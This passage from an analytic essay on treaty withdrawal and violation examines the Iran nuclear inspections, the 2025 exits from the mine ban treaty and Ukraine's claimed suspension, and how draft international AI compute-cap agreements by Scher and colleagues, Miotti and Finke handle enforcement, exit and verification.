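Inspection also could not undo what Iran had learned. American officials estimated that if Iran returned to the limits, its breakout time would rise again but stay below the original one year, because its engineers had gained experience with better centrifuges. They would keep that experience even if Iran exported its uranium and dismantled its machines. A clause that lets a party temporarily exceed its limits has the same problem whenever the party learns from the forbidden activity, as it surely would from training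 an oversized AI system.

The June 2025 attacks ended most of what remained. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily until then, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Murphy and Götz (2026) report in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* that seventeen months later inspectors had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November.

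The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, but it did not find that Iran had. Bushehr was still the only site open to inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

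Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. The findings may not have caused the attacks, but a government that expects its enemies to bomb the sites it declares has a reason to stop declaring them. By November 2026 there were no negotiations on new limits, and Trump had suggested that the United States did not need a deal.

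## The mine ban treaty after 2025

Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, so it could neither break the treaty nor leave it. But its conduct was the main reason five parties gave for withdrawing in 2025, and the reason Ukraine gave for claiming to suspend the treaty. In the earlier cases of Japan in 1934 and North Korea in 2003, the state whose conduct concerned the others was a party to the treaty and announced it was leaving.

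### A ban for all circumstances

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. In Article 1 of the convention (text published by the United Nations Mine Action Service, UNMAS), each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines. Parties must also destroy their stocks and clear the mined land they control. The convention does not ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

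Article 19 forbids reservations, so a state cannot join on the condition that its enemies also observe the ban, as France and Britain did when they joined the 1925 gas protocol.

Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice. The departing state must fully explain its reasons, though nobody can reject them. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict ends. This keeps the ban in force during the wars it was written for. It also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, because it can't withdraw once the fighting has started.

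Russia's mining of Ukraine could not release any party from the convention under the rules on material breach, because Russia is not a party and only a party can commit such a breach. The convention also has no equivalent of the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, which let parties respond to ships that outsiders built. A party that felt endangered by a non-party could withdraw completely or argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

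### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would leave. The notice dates below come from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the record of the December 2025 meeting of the parties.

| State | Announced its plan | Gave notice | Ceased to be a party |
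|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No state had left the convention before, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. All five said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had dramatically changed their security (UN News, 2025). They also promised to obey the law of war and keep supporting mine clearance. None of them was at war, so the exits took effect on schedule.

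Customary law probably doesn't replace the duties that withdrawing states gave up. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, a legal commentary, says it may be difficult to insist that Finland or Lithuania still has a customary duty to observe the ban. In this connection it mentions Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea, none of which has joined the convention.

Now that the treaty no longer binds them, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) takes these figures from the 2026 Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Latvia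 and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire mines, but mentions no such plan by Estonia.

### Did one exit lead to another?

The location of the states that left suggests a shared cause. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, five left and only Norway stayed. No party outside this region left. Mines injured Thai soldiers during Thailand's border conflict with Cambodia, but both countries stayed in the convention, although Article 20 might have delayed any withdrawal they attempted.

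The theory of participation gives no reason to expect a chain reaction here. In the model, one state's exit leads others to leave because they no longer benefit from its restraint. But mines on Estonian soil do not endanger Finland, and Finland would have had much the same reasons for wanting mines if Estonia had stayed.

The five governments did coordinate, however. Four announced their plans together, and three gave notice on the same day. Leaving together presumably made the decision easier to defend at home and abroad. This may have helped persuade Finland, although it had been considering an exit since late 2024. Ukraine then cited the five withdrawals as a precedent for its own step, but it was already fighting Russia and had reason enough to want mines without their example. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's caution about clusters of exits applies well here, because the governments had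 the same grievance and their example probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

### Ukraine's claim to suspend the treaty

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on 29 June 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). But because Ukraine was at war, Article 20 would have kept it bound until the war ended. In July parliament instead voted, with 299 deputies in favour, to suspend the convention until Russia's armed aggression stops completely, according to Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine suspends vital mine ban treaty* (2025) reports that the government introduced the law and that it was passed and signed within days, without public consultation.

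On 18 July, Ukraine sent the UN a one-sentence notice, which the depositary circulated as United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). It invokes the Vienna Convention in general and suspends the mine ban "as of July 17", the day before it was sent. Ukraine gives no reasons and claims no special urgency, so the notice falls well short of the Vienna Convention's procedure, which normally requires reasons and a three-month wait.

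Ukraine makes its fuller legal argument in the draft law. The mine ban convention doesn't mention suspension, and Ukraine takes this to mean that the Vienna Convention's general rules apply, including Article 62 on changed circumstances. Ukraine says that when it joined the mine ban, it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argues that it could not have foreseen a war with Russia, and that the invasion removed an essential basis of its consent.

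Ukraine's foreign ministry had made a related argument in June, when Ukraine still planned to withdraw. In a statement quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), it said Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". The ministry argued that this left Ukraine in an unequal position that restricted its right to self-defence under the UN Charter.

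### The objections

The most detailed reply is *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2025). It points out that the drafters took the words "under any circumstances" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where their established meaning already included war. The Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits reservations, which shows that parties can't make exceptions for themselves, even when another state attacks them.

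Article 20 is the hardest provision for Ukraine to get around. Under it, a state at war can't make its withdrawal take effect until the war ends, so Ukraine can't use Russia's 2007 argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. If Ukraine could suspend the ban immediately, the delay in Article 20 would be pointless.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also reject the claim that the war was unforeseeable. Ukraine may not have expected a war of this size or against this enemy, but it joined a treaty about weapons of war and must have considered that it might fight a war. Ukraine's delay also weakens its case. A state can lose the right to rely on changed circumstances if it carries on as though the treaty still applies, and Ukraine waited more than three years after the full-scale invasion to act.

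Their argument from Article 73 of the Vienna Convention is less decisive. That article leaves open any question that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states, and they cite a leading commentary for the view that Article 62 therefore doesn't cover this case. If so, Ukraine loses its main legal ground, but customary law still has to supply an answer. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on how war affects treaties would let a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty that is incompatible with that right, which fits the foreign ministry's complaint better than Article 62 does. However, the Commission's commentary makes an exception for treaties designed to apply in armed conflict, and the mine ban looks very much like one.

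Ukraine had trouble complying with the mine ban before it tried to suspend the convention. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Ukraine had not destroyed its old stockpile, as the convention requires, and that the United States announced in late 2024 that it would supply Ukraine with mines that no party may acquire.

### What the other parties did

Few governments objected individually. Human Rights Watch and the clinic had urged the parties to file objections by 17 October 2025, three months after the suspension's stated start date. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected that day, Norway followed on 20 October, and Colombia objected in December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine. New Zealand and France wrote to the UN about the suspension, and Australia and Britain issued a statement.

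Belgium and Norway had themselves suspended the CFE Treaty about two years earlier, although that treaty doesn't provide for suspension either. They can defend treating the two treaties differently, because they had accepted the CFE limits in return for limits on Russia. Russia had never offered restraint in exchange for the mine ban, so no state had joined it on that basis.

The parties discussed the matter in Geneva in December 2025. Ukraine did not attend, but the five departing states attended as parties because their notice periods had not yet expired. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's report, the meeting declared that no party may suspend the convention or its duties under it, and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with the other parties. It only "noted with regret" the five withdrawals and described them as an exercise of national sovereignty under Article 20.

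The decision settles how the parties as a group read their treaty and makes it harder for other governments to copy Ukraine. Handicap International's *Joint statement on Ukraine's suspension of Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) had warned that tolerating a suspension could weaken respect for any humanitarian treaty in wartime. But the parties imposed no penalty, and it's not clear what penalty they could have used. Ukraine received 28 per cent of the world's funding for mine clearance in 2025, and withholding that money would hurt the civilians the treaty is supposed to protect.

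By November 2026, Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types dropped by drones. The rule against leaving during a war thus did not stop Ukraine from using mines, but it did keep Ukraine in the convention. Ukraine's duties, including clearing mined land, therefore don't depend on it choosing to rejoin after the war.

Meanwhile, the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the convention in 2025 and 2026, bringing its membership to 162 after the five exits. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the states that had left to return quickly, according to Diena.lt's *JT*. The parties' next annual meeting opened in Geneva on 30 November. It was still under way on 3 December, according to *Sri Lanka elected Vice-President of Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Meeting*, from the Permanent Mission of Sri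 Lanka to the UN in Geneva.

### Should the ban depend on what an enemy does?

The governments that wanted to be free of the ban have a serious case. They joined between 2003 and 2012, when a large land war in Europe seemed unlikely. A small army defending a long border can use mines to slow an attacker it can't match in numbers, and if only the defender gives them up, the treaty helps the aggressor. Ukraine would also be laying mines mostly on its own land. Its government can argue that it is better placed than Norway or Colombia to weigh the danger mines pose to its civilians against the danger they face from Russian occupation.

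Defenders of the ban start with the people mines hurt, most of whom have no influence over whether an enemy army obeys the law. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians. If one side's use of mines released the other from the ban, the ban would lapse in the wars where armies most want to lay them. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2024 that the law of war "is made for humanity's darkest days". Campaigners point to Lebanon, which joined the convention during fighting on its own territory.

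The argument that the six governments joined in safer times is weaker than it seems, because they gave up their mines knowing that Russia was outside the treaty and had kept its own. They later came to think they were more likely to need mines. That change can justify leaving under a clause that allows it, as the five did, but it does little to support Ukraine's legal position. Whether leaving was wise is not a legal question, and depends largely on how much anti-personnel mines add to a defence that can still use anti-vehicle mines.

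Parties to a compute cap could also face a dangerous state that never joined. If they feared that this state would gain a decisive lead, a treaty like the mine ban would leave them only full compliance or complete withdrawal, while an escalator clause would give them an option in between. Drafters should be careful about copying the wartime rule in Article 20, because blocking withdrawal from an AI accord during a crisis would give a nervous government a reason to leave before the crisis began.

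## What draft AI agreements say about exit and violation

No binding accord that limits AI development appears to be in force, so governments have not yet had to choose among these clauses for AI. In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI risks but had not agreed to limit training. The detailed proposals on exit and enforcement come from researchers.

### Talks between the United States and China

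When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Each government promised only to exchange views and open the channel.

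The next exchange was due in November. Early that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session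 of the dialogue. Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

The incident channel could still help a later accord by letting a state explain an alarming event before the others treated it as a breach. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked how the two governments would define an incident and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in the same article that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

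### Three proposals

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier and much shorter draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends how a compute cap should end and how states should be able to leave it, but does not include a draft treaty.

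| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one training run | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Left open |
| Duration | Unlimited | No end date | Five years, extendable by two |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| What a leaver gives up | Large AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment | Nothing | Nothing |
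| Response to a violation | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Left open |

None of the three drafts would release the remaining parties when another state breaks the cap or leaves, and none includes an escalator clause. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the remaining parties would stay bound and act against the defector. Under the other two, they would also stay bound unless they withdrew by the ordinary route, agreed to end the accord or relied on the general law of treaties.

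### How Scher and colleagues would enforce a cap

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the computation used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site.

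Within 120 days, every party would have to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to reach the cap, which means few people could break it with unmonitored chips.

Some rules on chip production address the risk that a party will withdraw. The two countries that run the agreement could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no party could stockpile chips and then leave. Every sale of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would also need their approval, which they could give only after considering whether the buyer might withdraw.

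### Complaints and inspections

A party that suspects another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation under Article XI. The suspected party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the complaining party could take it to the Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China.

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. These steps would begin much sooner than the Vienna Convention's procedure, which normally requires a three-month wait. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, so a dispute that starts within hours could still last for months.

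The complaining party could also ask for a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a particular suspected site. Under Article X:

- the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus;
- the state where the site is located must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it;
- both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors;
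- no party has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

Article III requires consensus for all the council's proactive decisions and gives each member a veto over the agreement's technical body. It makes no exception for a member accused of a violation. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, and apparently a finding against itself. If the two agreed to inspect Brazil, Brazil could not block the inspection or a finding against it.

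Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. An AI accord could adopt the convention's rule, but not with a council of only the United States and China. If only the accused were barred from voting, the accuser would decide its own complaint, and if both were barred, nobody would be left to decide. The drafters would need a larger council or an outside panel to make the findings.

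Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies, and they expect neither the United States nor China to rely on the council alone. Each would run its own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence, and would receive everything the technical body learned. This would help each country detect violations by the other. But the council could not rule on a violation by either country without that country's consent, so the other would have to decide alone whether its evidence justified a response.

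### Protective actions

Article XII allows any single party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include military strikes on AI hardware, seizure of chips and sabotage by hacking. The target can be a party, a state that never joined or one that has left.

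Under the article, protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a party should use them only as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use protective actions to take territory or change a government. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

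In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action or treat it as a provocation. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. But a finding that the action was unnecessary would presumably need consensus, so the United States or China could block one against its own strike.

Article II lowers the evidence needed for a strike by requiring the parties to presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. This presumption would cover a company that trained an ordinary commercial model slightly above the cap, whatever it intended. The parties thus avoid an argument about motives that they could hardly settle in time. But the only remaining safeguards against an attack over a technical violation are the requirements of necessity, proportionality and last resort. Drafters could reserve the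 presumption for runs well above the cap, or for states that refuse to stop a run after a warning.

### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the draft AI agreement lets a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, the same ground allowed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CFE Treaty. Unlike those treaties, which let a departing state keep its weapons factories, the draft would require it to give up its large AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

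Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state would have 12 months to dispose of its AI hardware under supervision, either by sending it abroad to a recipient the Executive Council approves or by disabling it permanently. The other parties would have to be able to certify that the state could no longer train or run dangerous AI systems. After leaving, it could still face protective actions if credible evidence showed that it was working on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses. They cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty.

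The draft leaves two gaps. It doesn't remove a departing member from the Executive Council during the 12-month notice period, so if China gave notice, it could veto inspections of its own sites while it was supposed to be dismantling them. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the period ends and the state still has its chips. The state may have left and be responsible only for failing to hand them over, or its withdrawal may not have taken effect, in which case it is still bound by the cap.

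The remaining parties would need to know whether the departing state had validly withdrawn or was still bound, as they did after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drafters could settle this by making a withdrawal take effect only once inspectors have certified that the hardware is gone. The mine ban treaty has a similar condition: if the departing state is at war, its withdrawal is delayed until the war ends. A government might still ignore the condition and leave, but it would then be in clear breach.

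### Chips that need several countries' approval

A departing state might refuse to hand over its hardware, so Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that they left out of their main text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. The parties could also keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the agreement.

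The third suggestion is a licensing system. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would need continuing approval from several parties to keep running. If a state left the agreement, the others could shut down its chips by withholding approval, without having to bomb its data centres. They could restore the licences if the state came back.

The effect of a defection would depend on how many approvals a chip needed. Suppose the five states from the earlier example each hold a key. If every chip needs all five approvals, a defector loses the use of its chips, but it can also shut down everyone else's by refusing its approval. If any three approvals are enough, the four loyal states can keep their chips running without the defector. But three states could also combine to shut down the chips of a fourth that had done nothing wrong. To guard against this, the accord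 could require a finding of violation before any state refused approval, but the states would then need a body that could make the finding quickly.

Locks that could withstand a determined government don't yet exist. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal ones would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Existing chips would need new parts or close monitoring. A state that expected to leave the agreement would have a strong reason to hide some older chips or make its own without locks, and the other parties would have to find them.

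### A treaty that two states could start

Miotti's treaty also sets its cap at 10²⁴ operations, but it has few enforcement provisions. States would report large concentrations of chips, promise to negotiate the creation of an agency for checking on one another, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no sanctions, so after a violation the remaining parties would have to rely on the general rules on material breach and countermeasures.

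A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving the UN Secretary-General six months' notice and a statement of the events. Scher and colleagues don't require such a statement. A statement wouldn't prevent an exit, but the remaining parties would learn from it whether they could fix the problem.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Two ratifications might be enough to make the cap worthwhile if they came from the United States and China, but a treaty between two countries without large data centres would limit almost nothing. In the earlier model of identical states, where each state loses 10 by restraining itself and every state gains 3 from that restraint, two members would each be 4 a year worse off, so neither would have a good reason to ratify before the others.

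Miotti could have avoided this with a participation threshold that named the states with the most computing power and required them to remain members for the cap to apply. But any of the named states could then keep the accord from taking effect.

### Finke's four-month notice

In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO agree to cap compute. A few states outside the accord still have some ability to develop advanced AI, and the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. Finke recommends that the accord last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the accord by two years or end it.

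Finke's notice period is meant to protect parties from an outsider that catches up. Suppose a state outside the accord acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned construction of a much larger, gigawatt-scale one would take 12. If a party gave notice as soon as the work began, a four-month notice period would free it from the cap at about the time the outsider could start training. With the 12 months that Scher and colleagues require, the outsider could train for eight months before the party was free of the cap.

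Four months is shorter than most notice periods in the treaties that Koremenos and Nau studied, so a party that learned of the construction late would still be bound by the accord when the outsider finished. That party would also need enough computing power of its own by the day its withdrawal took effect. The accord would therefore have to let parties prepare during the notice period, and a party planning to cheat could use the same permission.

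Finke keeps the notice period short so that a threatened party can respond in time, while Scher and colleagues make it long to leave time to take away the departing state's chips. An accord could partly serve both purposes by allowing a faster exit when a party leaves because of an outsider's construction, provided that inspectors or another neutral body have confirmed it.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable state stayed outside the agreement. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a US-Soviet agreement that the United States left in 2002. The naval treaty only weakly supports this advice, because Japan was able to end it for all five powers.

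He also overlooks threats from inside the accord. Even if every capable state had joined, one of them might cheat, and the others might be unable to prove it. Without a withdrawal clause, they probably couldn't leave, and suspending the accord for breach could take a long time. The five-year term would limit the harm, because no state would be bound for decades.

Finke's appendix also contains two errors about past treaties. It gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months instead of three. It says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, although the naval treaty was then less than 13 years old. Neither error affects the four-month recommendation, which is based on how long data centres take to build.

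### Release clauses in company policies

AI companies face a similar problem when they promise safeguards that their rivals may not match. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

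This resembles the naval escalator clauses. It was stricter about proof, since the naval powers acted without any in 1938. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether it had met the conditions, and it could rewrite the policy at any time. A treaty with a similar clause could let someone other than the state seeking release decide whether the conditions are met and whether to change the terms.

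AI companies' policies already set conditions that a model must meet before release. Finke encourages the companies to develop these into conditions that would be sufficient for governments to raise an accord's compute cap.

### Is there still a right to leave?

One possible objection to Article XV is that its strict terms make the right to withdraw nominal. A state that withdrew would have to give up its most valuable AI hardware, and other countries might attack it if it tried to rebuild. Parties would also normally refuse to sell it AI chips. It would formally be free of inspections and research restrictions, but it could do little of what those rules had prevented.

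Scher and colleagues accept most of this description and think the arrangement is necessary. In their view, superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so no state can have a right to leave in order to build it. They can also reply that leaving adds no new risk of attack, because Article XII already applies both to parties and to states that never joined. A government that left for another reason and stayed away from dangerous AI would have little to fear if the others applied the article honestly.

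A government that wanted to leave might prefer to cheat secretly rather than give notice, because notice would start a 12-month process of losing its chips. Finke makes the related argument that an accord which preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. The clause's threat of attack would also be weakest against the United States and China, the two states whose departure would do the most damage. Either might be able to attack a small country's data centre, but neither could attack the other's without risking nuclear war.

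Penalties short of force might deter them better. David Manheim, who works on AI policy, has proposed penalties larger than what a state gains by defecting alone. In the model with five identical states, a state that leaves gets 12 a year instead of 5, so the penalty would have to exceed 7. The other four gain 2 each by keeping the accord, or 8 in total. Together they could lose a little less than 8 a year by punishing the defector and still be better off than if the accord collapsed. Trade sanctions might achieve this if they hurt the defector nearly as much as they hurt the others.

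But each of the four would be tempted to leave the cost to the others, so the accord would have to fix their shares in advance. If a government believed that the first superintelligence would give it lasting military supremacy, no realistic sanction would outweigh that advantage. The proposal works better against governments that expect only an ordinary economic advantage, or that fear what they might build.

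### Force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but they would have to interpret "about to happen" very broadly to cover an AI system that might become dangerous months or years after its training.

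Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. They mention the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These examples show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but not that doing so is lawful. In 1981, however, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter, although Israel had claimed self-defence.

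The states that joined would have accepted Article XII in advance, which makes a strike against one of them somewhat easier to justify. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent by treaty to future attacks on its own territory. The treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. Force against a non-party would therefore require genuine self-defence or authorisation by the Security Council, which the United States and China could each veto.

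Scher and colleagues also reply that governments that feared for their survival would act whatever the treaty said, so it should state when they may act and require them to explain themselves. A clear threat may also deter better than a vague one. This is a fair argument for limiting protective actions, but it doesn't make them legal. The draft could drop the advance permission for military strikes and keep the duties to try other measures first, publish reasons and stop when the danger has passed.

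The threat of force may also undermine the monitoring that the agreement depends on. Scher and colleagues want each party to gather its AI chips in declared facilities, partly because these are easier to watch and disable. Iran's experience gives governments a reason to leave some sites undeclared. Chip locks would weaken that reason, since the other parties could shut down a facility without destroying it.

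### States that never join

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must reach every country but that not every country has to join the accord, while some critics of AI treaties consider an accord useless without universal membership. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but the two did nothing about other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years. They think a coalition led by both could persuade most of the remaining states to join and prevent the rest from developing superintelligence.

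Members could keep buying AI chips under supervision, while outsiders normally could not buy them at all. This form of club reciprocity gives states a reason to join and to stay. It is more plausible for AI than for most technologies because so few companies supply the chips and the machines needed to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, reportedly makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

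The coalition's advantage might not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, just above the level at which monitoring begins. An outsider could then use a modest number of chips to train a system that now requires a large data centre.

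The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, but this restriction would bind only the parties. If an outsider discovered a more efficient method, the coalition could lower its cap to match. That would tighten the limits on member states without slowing the outsider, and give members a new reason to leave.

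## How verification changes the choice in an AI accord

When one of the five states breaks the compute cap, the other four need to know how much their own restraint still helps, which depends on what makes large training runs dangerous. They also need to know how long they can safely keep it up, which depends on how soon they learn what the defector is doing.

### Are the duties under the cap interdependent?

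Under Article 60, any of the four could suspend the cap for itself if the cap's duties are so interdependent that one state's breach radically changes every party's position.

The argument that the obligations are interdependent rests on competition. Governments would accept a cap partly to stop a rival from getting a much more capable system first. If a defector gets one, it may gain a military or economic lead that the others can't make up, and the lead grows for as long as they keep to the cap. Restraint by one side may also add little safety, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A state that develops AI carefully still faces the hazards of systems that others develop carelessly, and it has weakened its own AI industry.

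The argument against joining the race is that each extra racer adds danger. Suppose that each state racing to build more powerful systems independently creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would harm all five states. If only the defector races, the chance is 10 per cent. If the other four join in, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. By keeping to the cap, the four avoid adding about 31 percentage points of risk, though the defector's 10 per cent remains.

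These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each racer's risk is independent of the others'. States that train their systems in similar ways may all make the same mistake, in which case five racers are hardly more dangerous than one. Competition could also lead each state to take fewer precautions. If that raised each racer's risk to 15 per cent, the total risk from five racers would be about 56 per cent.

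Governments may also trust their own engineers more than others do. A government that puts its own risk at 2 per cent would expect its joining the race to raise the total risk from 10 to about 12 per cent, while neighbours who put that government's risk at 10 per cent would expect the total to reach 19 per cent. If each state may suspend the cap for itself, the first to do so may be the one most optimistic about its own laboratories.

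A compute cap is therefore interdependent as a protection against rivals, but much less so as a protection against accidents. A breach by a leading AI power plausibly changes everyone's position radically, because the others joined to prevent the lead that such a breach creates. That claim is harder to make when a state with a few thousand chips trains one model slightly over the limit. The accord could let each state suspend the cap for itself after a large breach by a leading power, and forbid this in all other cases.

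### How long the four can wait

The four can safely keep to the cap during an investigation only if detection, decision and restart together take less than the defector's breakout time. Restart means building a comparable system of their own once they are free of the cap.

Suppose the defector needs ten months to break out, because it has to work in secret with fewer chips. The others detect the violation after two months, take one month to decide and need four to restart. They are ready after seven months, three months before the defector finishes. The three-month notice that Article 65 normally requires would use up that whole margin.

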